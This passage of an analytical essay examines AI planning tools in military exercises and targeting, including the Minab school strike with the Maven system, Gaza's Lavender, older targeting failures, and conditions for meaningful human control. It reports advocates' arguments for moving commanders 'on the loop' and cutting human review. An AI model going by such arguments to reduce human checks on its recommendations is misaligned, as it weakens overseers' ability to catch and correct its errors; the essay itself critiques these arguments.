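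At US Forces Japan, the drafts addressed the more basic question of what the headquarters is for. It handles military readiness, the alliance with Japan, policy and diplomacy. Each draft organised these duties neatly by favouring one role over the others. The planners concluded that no single scheme would fit and recommended that the commander accept three roles, each with its own missions. Denzel's essay argues for deliberate imbalance, and this example fits it slightly awkwardly because the commander did not rank the three roles. Denzel answers that the commander could still set priorities within each role. A Royal Australian Air Force learning page now presents much the same lesson about AI and priorities.

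US Space Command tried something that looks similar at a summit on 18–21 November 2025. More than 70 leaders formed four teams, each of which looked at the command's campaign from a different angle, such as that of a supporting or a supported headquarters. The teams used three AI tools, switching tools on the second day, and fed them documents that staff had selected. Each team had to produce a tentative concept of operations. Staff then verified the output, which an organiser quoted in U.S. Space Command's *USSPACECOM hosts first AI-enabled summit* (2025) called "AI generated, human curated". The best material was to go into the command's 2026 campaign order.

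The four angles could have served Denzel's purpose, but the planners wanted "a high number of options". The official account doesn't record where any option failed or what the staff rejected, and it includes no measure of whether the order improved. Curating the options also doesn't prevent the triage trap, in which reviewers never see the options a system left out.

### Whether a model can handle the unprecedented

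Wilcox and Metcalf make the broader claim that generative AI cannot reason about unprecedented situations. They distinguish induction, which predicts from earlier observations, from abduction, which they define as deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable. (Philosophers usually use "abduction" to mean reasoning to the best explanation, as a doctor does from symptoms.) They argue that command requires abduction, but language models can only do induction because they learn from existing text.

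The main example is an exercise on 1 July 2025, in which Army strategists in training drew up a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. The students' final policy was far less aggressive than the one the AI tool Donovan first recommended. But neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. The facilitator said students had been leaving Taiwan out of their proposals since it stopped being a popular topic in the news.

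Taiwan is a poor test of the claim because people have written a lot about it as a possible cause of war between China and the United States, so a model could raise it from its training text alone. GPT-4o left it out despite having plenty of relevant material, and so did the students. The facilitator noticed the gap by comparing this class with earlier ones, which is induction by Wilcox and Metcalf's own definition. They don't report that anyone asked Donovan what the proposals had left out. The game on 18 July doesn't support their claim either, since running short of resources is one of the oldest problems in war.

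Wilcox had also made the claim before either exercise, in a May 2025 article with Barry on the "neocentaur", their model for teaming people with AI. The article quotes the scholars Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen on the several kinds of inference that command requires. The July exercises therefore illustrate a view that Wilcox already held. The theory behind it isn't conclusive, because officers learn from the past too, and many new plans combine old ideas. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves write that AI arranges existing concepts into new patterns. To find out how much that helps a planner, researchers would need to give both officers and current models a scenario whose crucial feature appears in no published text.

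Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal and say it indicates what is likely to happen unless users are trained and models improve. The evidence does support a more modest worry, that a tool working from what the staff gives it can miss what the staff misses. If no officer or document mentions market day, the AI planner may not mention it either.

### How much weight the reports can bear

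The accounts agree that language models are useful for sorting long documents, putting ideas into the required format and keeping track of figures, and that people have to check the results. None proposes letting the system make the commander's decision. Their agreement on this is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the writers learned the same doctrine, under which the commander decides, and several cite it as their reason.

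The reports differ on who should produce the first version of a plan. In the two accounts with the best results, from the brigade and the Command and General Staff College, officers devised the courses of action and AI worked on them afterwards. The War College team that nearly lost its game had started from a machine's draft. Three cases could easily fall into this pattern by chance, but having officers draft first is the most practical suggestion in the reports and would be fairly easy to test.

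| Case | Tool | Comparison with people working without AI | Who wrote the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army War College, July 2025 | Donovan with GPT-4o | No results reported | Researchers, one of them on the college's staff |
| Marine Command and Staff College | Unnamed language model tool | None, only surveys and usage data | A teacher and a graduate |
| Army Command and General Staff College | Agent on Vantage | Other student groups, selection not explained | Instructors and students who took part |
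| Brigade at Fort Polk | Several unnamed tools | A general impression of other brigades | Three officers on its staff |
| US Forces Japan | Claude Sonnet in Maven, and Ask Sage | None | One of its planners |
| US Space Command | Three unnamed tools | None | The command itself |

Participants in a trial know best what happened, but they often want it to have worked, and a staff whose trial went badly may never write about it. Wilcox has the opposite bias, having warned against these tools beforehand. Even Scale AI, which sells Donovan, writes in *Agentic Warfare* that wargaming with AI has produced promising pilots but "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine and purchasing.

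Newer models have replaced GPT-4o since the War College games, so some of the errors in these reports may already be rare. Fewer errors wouldn't necessarily help a team that finds it hard to abandon a first draft.

The tools would also face harder conditions in real operations than in these exercises. The brigade's software ran on an unclassified network that nobody was jamming, and the captains advise staffs to assume that connections will fail and to practise planning without AI. Exercise organisers also supply tidy data. CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, a set of case studies from a Georgetown University research centre, found that the main obstacle to AI decision support was getting the data, much of which is in individual units' PowerPoint slides and home-made spreadsheets. If an AI planner can't read the battalion spreadsheet that records how many trucks still run, it may plan the food convoy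 with trucks that are in the workshop.

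## What happened in real operations

Data in real operations can be out of date, whereas exercise organisers can tidy theirs beforehand. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American planners were working from target files that went back years, and American forces hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab in the first hours. The planners also used AI to suggest and rank targets. Most of the public information about this use of AI comes from unnamed officials, and it concerns the choice of targets more than the choice between whole courses of action.

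### A thousand targets in a day

The main tool was the Maven Smart System. As the United States prepared for a possible attack, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). AI tools also assessed the strikes afterwards.

The role of Anthropic's language model Claude inside Maven is less clear. Two people told the Post that Claude and Maven together had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a more modest role, scanning and summarising documents. A summary can still affect which target an officer picks, especially if it leaves out a mention of a school. No public account traces a particular target to something Claude wrote.

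American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 5,500 by 11 March, or about 460 a day. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* quotes a sworn declaration in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the military had used AI to fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The Intercept (2026) reported that, according to the monitoring group Airwars, the first days of the war involved far more targets than any recent American or Israeli campaign.

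War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by a thousand strikes and gets roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. This figure describes the pace of the campaign and doesn't measure how long any review took. Staffs had built target lists before the war, and several teams can review targets at once. If ten teams had shared the work evenly around the clock, each would have had more than 14 minutes per target.

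There is better evidence about an earlier step, preparing a list of proposed targets, which includes judging how each one serves the operation's objectives. This used to take staffs hours. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Maven had reduced much of this work to several minutes, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation who spoke to Bloomberg. In principle, the staff could have used the time saved to check the list. But the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, at a pace the software made possible, and the officials said this order left less time to finalise targets.

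People also kept the formal power to approve strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom) and ran the American campaign, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Legal advisers normally review each nominated target before a three-star commander approves it, and sensitive targets can go to someone more senior. David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is whether AI supports this process or controls it. If the staff followed the usual process on 28 February, AI only supported the strike on Minab.

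### The school in Minab

Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian authorities have given death tolls as high as 180. Abdollah Karyanipak, a municipal worker whose sons, aged seven and eight, were both killed, told the Post that he was waiting for them at the front door when the building was hit.

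Satellite images show that by about 2016 the school was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had a website and, according to Military Times, was active on social media. Eight munitions experts told the Post that a video appeared to show a Tomahawk, a missile neither Iran nor Israel has, striking a building near the school. Stewart and Ali report in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that within days of the strike US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. In late September the US government had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

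The reason American forces aimed at the school is much less certain, because accounts differ. In March, one person told the Post that the military had identified the building as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the New York Times reported that Centcom officers had set the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. In September, Bloomberg's sources said the site still had its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The same month, a United Nations fact-finding mission said the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was there, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

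Two different mistakes could have contributed: nobody updated an old label in a file, and somebody believed a false tip without checking it well enough.

Bloomberg reports that an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the Minab site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The analyst apparently did much the same as the officer in the invented town, who remembers market day and asks who checked the map, but did it seven years early, and the information didn't reach the people choosing targets.

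### Whether AI nominated the school

Early reports did not establish that AI had nominated the school. Albergotti, writing less than three weeks after the strike, blames human analysts. Former military officials told him that the compound had probably been on a target list Centcom had compiled over decades. People would have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike, but they had little reason to doubt it without comparing new satellite images with old ones. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site was not already on a list.

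According to Bloomberg, people involved in the investigation said that the Minab site was entered into Maven with its uncorrected classification, along with other potential targets, and that Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. If they are right, people introduced the error and the software passed it on with a recommendation. The March reports hadn't established that much, but Bloomberg's account still doesn't show that AI found the target. It also doesn't show whether a staff without Maven would have picked the same building, which seems quite possible because the Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list of priorities.

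Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. Later changes to Maven give this some support. After the strike, Palantir, which makes Maven, added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. But such checks protect an army only if its software runs them.

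Some Centcom staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale information anyway, and the officials could not explain why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. So officers may have assumed the software was checking the files, while the company regarded that as the government's job. This would be an error of omission, which the aircraft-recognition experiments could not measure.

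The Pentagon has not disclosed who approved the target, what that person saw or how long the review took. It is also unclear whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, which Albergotti's sources describe as the usual step when a reviewer notices an anomaly.

### Missing reviewers and a missing report

The Pentagon used to have more staff working to keep strikes from hitting civilian sites such as schools. Its civilian-harm teams helped commanders confirm that targets were military, drew up "no strike" lists and suggested smaller weapons, according to Michigan Public (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by about 90%. Bloomberg reports that fewer than 20 people remained across several teams, and that Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one.

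Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the group out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not tell whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

The Pentagon inspector general's May 2026 review found that the programme as a whole had lost staff, its funding had ended and its steering committee had lapsed, which supports the wider account of its decline. The staffing figures for Centcom and the link to Minab come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources and do not appear in Military Times's summary of the review.

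In March, Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside Centcom, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon still said the investigation was continuing. No final report appears to be public, and the Pentagon has not announced any punishments.

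The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly. The duty to verify a target applies whether or not software recommended it. As Reuters reports it, the mission's finding concerns the United States and doesn't identify the officer who approved the strike.

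### Twenty seconds per name in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that it had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack.

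At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The officers also said that a check of several hundred names had found the system right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine every target independently. Outsiders can't check either account against the records of individual strikes. The 20-second figure is a claim by people who say they did the work, not a measured average, so it can't be assumed to apply to every Israeli strike.

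Even by the officers' account, the software did not require the short reviews. They said their superiors kept demanding more targets and, for a time, allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment similarly said, at the congressional hearing that Military Times covered, that if commanders decide in advance how much civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within limits that people set.

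The officers' account also seems to conflict with the *Black Box Warfare* experiments, in which Israeli military personnel became more reluctant to follow an AI system as expected collateral damage rose. Both could be accurate, because participants in an experiment can reject a recommendation without disobeying anyone, while an officer in a targeting unit may have a superior waiting for the next target's name.

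One of Abraham's sources, an officer, trusted a statistical system more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The machine "did it coldly", he said, "and that made it easier." Ronald Arkin hoped that machines without anger would make war more restrained, but by this officer's account the lack of anger made it easier to approve killings.

### Four older cases

Official investigations describe several earlier failures in much more detail. The crews of the USS Vincennes and a Patriot missile battery supervised automated air defences. In Kunduz and Kabul, people chose the targets without any known help from AI.

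| Case | Who decided | What they could see | How long they had | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 (290 killed) | The ship's captain | Radar tracks and spoken reports from the crew | Less than four minutes | No discipline. The US later paid compensation |
| Patriot battery, 2003 (2 killed) | The battery's crew | A symbol for an incoming missile | About a minute | No known punishment |
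| Kunduz, 2015 (42 killed) | A ground commander and a gunship crew | The crew saw the building. The commander did not | The firing lasted about half an hour | 16 people faced administrative measures, none criminal charges |
| Kabul, 2021 (10 killed) | A strike commander | Drone video of a car | About eight hours | No discipline |

The captain of the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an aircraft took off from Iran and flew towards his ship. The ship's recordings later showed that it was climbing and sending a civilian signal. Crew members told him that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The ship's combat system had the correct altitude, but its displays did not clearly show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare readings during the battle. The captain approved firing on the aircraft based on what the crew told him.

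On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery's system classified a British Tornado jet as a radar-seeking missile. The jet's identification signal was not working, and the crew, thinking they were under attack, shot it down. British investigators found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down an American Navy jet, killing the pilot.

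The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that the Patriot system had been largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust it. Such trust makes sense in a war with many enemy missiles, but in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 4,000 sorties for every missile the batteries engaged, so even a low rate of false alarms put many friendly crews at risk. The captain of the Vincennes should have relied more on the machine's data, while the Patriot crew should have doubted the system's label, so general advice to trust machines more, or less, would have helped in only one of these cases.

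In Kunduz, an American gunship was supposed to attack a building the Taliban had seized, but instead attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières a few hundred metres away. The crew had taken off in a hurry without a full briefing. When their targeting system pointed to an open field, they looked for a building that matched a verbal description and found the hospital. Later in the flight the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description. They sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters about a minute before firing, but nobody there realised in time that the coordinates matched a hospital on the no-strike list.

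The Kabul strike was a much slower mistake. Three days after a bombing at the airport killed 13 American service members, analysts followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed the driver was preparing another attack. He was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation and was carrying water containers. The strike killed ten people, seven of them children, and video from two minutes before the launch showed a child at the scene. The Air Force's inspector general blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, but found no violation of the law. After the strike, the Biden administration built up the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which Hegseth later cut.

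### What an approval proves

In each of the four older cases, somebody had the authority to hold fire. If Centcom followed its usual process, somebody had that authority at Minab too. A human approval shows that the organisation gave a person the final decision, but it is poor evidence that the person knew what was in the building. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

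More time would have given the Vincennes and Patriot crews a better chance, but the Kabul analysts had all day and spent it collecting evidence that seemed to confirm what they already believed. In Kunduz and Minab, the organisation already had the information that should have stopped the attacks, on a no-strike list and in an analyst's note. A commander who spends an extra hour on the same summary will not find information held in another system.

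Human approval didn't guarantee accountability either, even when people had planned without AI. The military took action against 16 people after Kunduz and against nobody after Kabul. In the Iran war, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers on 1 March at a port in Kuwait where commanders had moved an operations centre. Soldiers told the Associated Press that commanders had ignored warnings about the port's weak defences. The Army concluded that "every effort" had been made to prevent the deaths, and the unredacted parts of its report contain no recommendation for discipline, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). No public evidence connects AI to the decision to move the centre.

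Still, investigators can usually ask people what they saw and why they believed it. War on the Rocks notes that the Kabul review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed, and warns that armies will be unable to learn this way if an AI system nominates targets through steps nobody can trace. By contrast, the failures reported so far at Minab, an outdated classification and a note in an unconnected system, are easy to understand once somebody looks for them.

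### Why the cases can't show who plans better

Counting Kunduz and Kabul against human planners and Minab against AI can't settle the comparison, because these cases became famous for going wrong. The September hearing opened with a case that went right. In Kirkuk in 2004, an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The military has little reason to investigate an attack that never happened, whether a sergeant or software prevented it.

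To compare error rates, researchers would need to know how many of the 5,500 targets in Iran were mistakes, and how many mistakes a staff without Maven would have made with the same files and deadline. At the hearing, Feldstein asked to what extent the Pentagon is checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Without such data, they cannot separate the effect of the software from the effects of the faster pace and the cuts to civilian-harm staff, because all three were present on 28 February.

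A lower error rate might not mean fewer deaths. Suppose a staff without AI attacks 100 targets and gets two wrong, while a staff with AI attacks 1,000 in the same time and gets ten wrong. The staff with AI has halved the error rate, from 2% to 1%, but hit five times as many wrong targets. Whether that counts as better planning depends partly on whether the 900 additional attacks were worth making.

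## What it takes to keep a human being in command of planning

Somebody has to decide whether 900 additional attacks are worth making, and a commander who has the last word may not consider the question. At *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing on 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn told members of Congress that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control. According to Military Times, she said that in many situations the person who makes the final decision doesn't necessarily have enough information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that when AI speeds up targeting, it can be hard to tell whether a human exercised any meaningful discernment before a strike.

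Meaningful human control means that a person has the understanding, time and authority to change the outcome, rather than only giving formal approval. The campaign group Article 36 wrote about the idea in 2013 in relation to autonomous weapons. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (2026), Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini extend it to AI that only gives advice, because a person can approve every action and still be unable to catch the system's mistakes. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) argues for meaningful human control of the US Department of Defense's AI.

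The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that at the March session of the UN weapons talks, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the choice between these terms as less important than what they describe. That seems right, but "meaningful" is no clearer than the Pentagon's "appropriate". Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) calls its limits subjective and ambiguous. The standard is useful only if somebody can check whether a particular headquarters meets it.

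### Six conditions

Mysyshyn's testimony, the experiments on reviewers and the strikes that went wrong suggest six conditions to check. The commander needs relevant information, enough time, competence, a real alternative and the authority to refuse a plan. The headquarters also needs to keep a record.

Nearly every commander has the formal authority to refuse an AI planner's recommendation, but their authority in practice depends on how hard it is to refuse. A brigade commander who needs the division's permission to depart from the planner's first choice has less practical authority than one who only has to note a reason. Commanders also need to keep their authority after they approve a plan, and Mysyshyn wants tests to examine whether operators can interrupt a system.

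Only a small part of the available information is relevant to the commander. In the town, the commander needs to know when somebody last looked at the market, who each plan would endanger and what goal the staff gave the planner. At Minab, somebody could presumably have refused the target, but an analyst's note about changes at the site was in a system that the people choosing targets didn't see.

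Competence requires knowledge of both the town and the AI system. Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, told the hearing that small changes in input can substantially change a statistical AI system's output. An officer who knows this can enter the objective twice, in different words, and check whether the system still ranks the artillery plan first. Chapa called for special training for people who work with targeting and intelligence systems. Amoroso and colleagues want training to produce "reflective skepticism" as well as familiarity with procedures. An article in The Cipher Brief that is otherwise enthusiastic about AI agents warns that reducing planning to a button click could weaken critical analysis in future leaders. The commander doesn't need all this knowledge personally, as long as the officers who have it can make themselves heard.

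The chatbot experiments suggest that distrusting a plan does a commander little good without an alternative ready at the deadline. A workable alternative is either a second plan that the staff has already checked or a delay that the brigade can survive. Most of the work on second plans will turn out to be unnecessary, but the staff can't know in advance which ones will be needed.

Without the record, nobody can find out later whether the other conditions held, although it gives the commander no extra control on the day. Chapa noted that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system arrived at a recommendation, but the staff can still write down which data and software version the system used, what the commander saw, how long the review took and why the commander agreed. Somebody outside the unit then has to read the record. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the hearing that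 information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers rather than governments. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, proposes independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. Such boards should probably also review some plans that went well, since a carelessly approved plan can succeed by luck.

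Meeting one condition fully doesn't make up for missing another. The analysts in Kabul, for example, had plenty of time and still got it wrong. Commanders can't supply most of these conditions themselves. A colonel can't give the staff another day if the division has set the deadline, or connect two databases that the Pentagon bought separately. When the conditions aren't met, whoever set the pace or cut the staff is partly responsible.

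Headquarters without any AI often fail to meet these conditions too, as the Kunduz strike showed. The conditions should apply to every staff, because it would be unfair to hold only AI-assisted staffs to them. AI makes them harder to meet because it gives people much more to review.

### Who settles what

The conditions apply at each step of planning, not only at approval. One reasonable division of work looks like this.

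| Step | The commander settles | The staff checks | AI may |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and limits | Purpose, priorities, acceptable risk | Conflicts with higher orders | Extract tasks and point out contradictions |
| Drafts | Which priorities to try out | Assumptions, against the original sources | Write drafts and look for ways they fail |
| Comparison | How much each harm counts | Forecasts and what they leave out | Calculate when the ranking changes |
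| Legal advice | Whether the expected harm is excessive | Targets and precautions, with a lawyer | Find rules and list protected sites |
| Approval | Which plan, and why | Whether the order matches the plan | Put the order into the required format |
| Changes during execution | Changes that endanger new people or alter the objective | Whether the reported facts are true | Watch conditions and propose repairs |

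The commander should write down the intent and limits before anyone opens the AI planner. Amoroso and colleagues describe anchoring, the tendency of later judgements to stay close to whatever a person saw first. If the commander first sees a polished artillery plan, he or she may write an intent that just describes that plan.

Hurley (2026), an F-15 pilot, writes about armed drones in *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies*, but his advice on limits also fits AI planners. He thinks human planners should keep authority over actions whose effects go beyond the immediate fight, such as changing the time of an attack or taking more risk. They might let a drone contribute sensor data to identify an aircraft, but leave people to decide whether to declare it hostile and whether to fire. He also wants the guidance to be explicit, because machines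 can miss implied tasks. A captain told to open a road understands that the bridge should still carry trucks afterwards, but instructions to an AI planner should state this.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the US defence research institute INSS, says descriptions of an AI system should specify which of its functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits will work in practice. The practical part is easy to neglect. A limit such as "no artillery near the clinic" needs a distance, a map that shows the clinic, and something that stops the order if the planner ignores the limit.

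The drafts should differ in their priorities, as Denzel's do, and not just in the direction of the attack. Each should list its main assumptions, with their sources and dates, and the fact that would make the plan fail. For the artillery plan, an entry might read, "Assumes the market is empty, based on a drone flight on Tuesday. Fails if traders come on Thursday." An officer can check an entry like this in a few minutes.

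War on the Rocks suggests also using AI as a live red team, an opponent that keeps testing recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This could catch many mistakes. But a red team that relies on the planner's map will also treat the market as empty, so it needs other sources or an officer who has been to the town.

In the comparison, AI can clarify the commander's choice without making it. In the invented forecasts for the town, the less deadly of the two attacks kills 12 people, and the detour delays the food by three days. If each day without food counts as *w* deaths, the detour is the best plan as long as 3*w* is less than 12, so the ranking changes at *w* = 4. If each resident's death counts double, the lower total for an attack is 14, and the ranking changes at about 4.7. Software can find these numbers immediately. The commander then has to decide whether a day's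 delay is worse than about four deaths. That is a horrible question, but a much clearer one than whether the artillery plan deserves its score of 87.

Legal advice should come while the staff can still change the plan, before they have a favourite. According to War on the Rocks, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser consider whether it should. The article gives the hypothetical example of a strike on an enemy commander who is in secret ceasefire talks. The strike would be lawful but would almost certainly end the talks. Similarly, a lawyer might find the house-by-house plan for the town lawful, but the brigade might still be wrong to choose it if the armed group is about to accept a truce.

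When approving a plan, the commander should explain why in a few sentences of his or her own, including which alternative came second and what would cancel the plan. Someone also has to check the finished order against the approved plan, because the tools at Fort Polk reversed lines on the map and got unit names wrong.

*Beyond Linear Planning*, an article from Marine Corps University, treats planning as something that continues while a force carries out the plan, because a rigid plan can't survive in war. An AI planner could propose changes at any hour. If it proposes swapping two fuel trucks, a captain can approve the change. If a bridge falls and it proposes a crossing beside a clinic, the change puts different people in danger, so the decision goes back to the commander. Because the commander has to sleep at some point during a 72-hour operation, a deputy whom the commander has named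 and briefed can decide instead.

### How long the checking takes

At the speed a US general reported for the Air Force's software, an AI planner writes ten drafts in eight seconds. If one reviewer needs five minutes for each draft, which is rather short for a plan that may kill people, the review takes 50 minutes. The software then accounts for less than 0.3% of the total time, and making it ten times faster would save about seven seconds.

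The Air Force's human crews took about 16 minutes to write three plans. With the same five minutes of review for each plan, they would finish in 31 minutes, sooner than a staff reviewing ten machine-written plans. The staff would save time only by generating fewer drafts with the software. With three drafts, the staff would finish in about 15 minutes.

Comparing the drafts adds to the work. Ten drafts make 45 pairs, while three make only three. At an assumed two minutes per pair, comparing them all would take an hour and a half for ten drafts and six minutes for three. A sensible officer would discard the clearly weak drafts first, but three distinct plans are still easier to judge than ten variations. In the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, two companies each produced about 300 solutions per problem. At five minutes per solution, one person would need about 25 hours to read one company's set,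 an hour more than the brigade staff has for all its planning.

Once the operation is under way, recommendations may arrive continuously. If 60 arrive each hour and each takes six minutes to check, that is 360 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy six reviewers with no slack. If each reviewer works 45 minutes in the hour and spends the rest eating, talking to colleagues or dealing with a difficult case, the headquarters needs eight reviewers at a time, or 24 to cover three eight-hour shifts.

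At 60 recommendations an hour, a single reviewer has one minute for each. A reviewer who takes six minutes can check only ten an hour, leaving 50 unread. If every recommendation needs approval, those 50 go out of date, and some useful changes come too late. If recommendations proceed unless somebody stops them, 50 changes an hour take effect unread, even though the reviewer is officially supervising them.

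Real numbers can be higher. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine’s Frontline* reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera footage, or about 71 an hour. People still validate the targets and decide where to use scarce munitions. Many of these targets need far less than six minutes, since an analyst can often recognise a tank in seconds. But the article raises the question of when validation by exhausted people stops being a real check.

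It would make sense for a staff to spend little time on minor changes, such as the order of the fuel trucks, and a lot on serious ones, such as anything that moves danger from one group to another. They could check all the serious changes and a sample of the minor ones. If AI sorts the changes, it may label a serious one as minor, so someone also has to look through the minor ones for mistakes.

Checking an AI system's output can use up all the time the system saves. Amoroso and colleagues make this point about proposals to use AI to detect nuclear attacks, in which missiles usually arrive less than 30 minutes after launch. Even a very accurate system could occasionally give a false alarm, and acting on one could start a nuclear war. People would therefore have to verify every warning, which might take more time than the system saved.

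### An enemy who will not wait

While the brigade checks its drafts, the armed group by the bridge may be laying mines. An article in Small Wars Journal makes the most extreme version of this objection about speed. It predicts that in a war between armies using artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most things people can, the side that slows down for human intervention will have its forces shattered. The article still leaves the decision to start such a war to people, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before.

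Benjamin Jensen (not the lawyer who wrote about Article 57) and Strohmeyer make a more practical case in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a report from the think tank CSIS. They argue that American staffs, which still follow a 200-year-old Napoleonic model, are too slow and that China could disrupt them with long-range strikes and electronic attacks. AI can shorten some decisions from days to minutes, so they recommend smaller staffs. The Conversation's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) calls the current habit of adding people to solve increasingly complex problems the "Napoleonic staff trap", a term that would also apply to hiring 24 reviewers to keep up with a machine.

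Jensen and Strohmeyer want people to verify the software's recommendations and take over if the networks fail, and they don't conclude that commanders should stop approving plans. But a smaller staff has fewer people to verify recommendations, so it would have to request fewer or accept more of them unchecked.

Tadross and Jonker of Scale AI want commanders on the loop, supervising the AI rather than reviewing every packet of data by hand, which they call a "fatal bottleneck". They argue that war plans can take two years to write, and that a war with China might not leave even two days. They compare an army with AI agents to a chess player who makes three moves for each one the opponent makes.

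These advocates are not independent of each other. Strohmeyer is Scale AI's director of agentic warfare and strategy, and the Pentagon's AI office supported the CSIS report. Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer had already written about the subject together in *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (2025). Scale AI claims that the first nation to fully use such agents in military decisions will shape the century. These ties are a reason to want evidence from people who aren't selling the software, though they don't make the advocates wrong about speed.

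The objection is most convincing for narrow decisions that take seconds, such as how to respond to an incoming missile, when there is no time to convene a staff. Planning an operation usually allows more time. The brigade has 72 hours to open the road, and 50 minutes of review is a little over 1% of that. Unlike chess pieces, engineers and trucks take time to reach the river, however quickly the software wrote the plan. And a commander can choose between the artillery plan and the detour without reading every packet of data. The bottleneck that Tadross and Jonker describe is a reason to automate the sorting of reports, but a much weaker reason to automate approval.

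Planning is sometimes urgent. Suppose the infantry are stuck on the bridge and the armed group is moving a mortar into range. A commander who spends 50 minutes on ten drafts may lose thirty soldiers, and those deaths count too. For such cases, the Army already has the commander order a single course of action and war-game it mentally. A commander who knows the town can do this in a few minutes, perhaps using AI to check the distances, and still make the decision.

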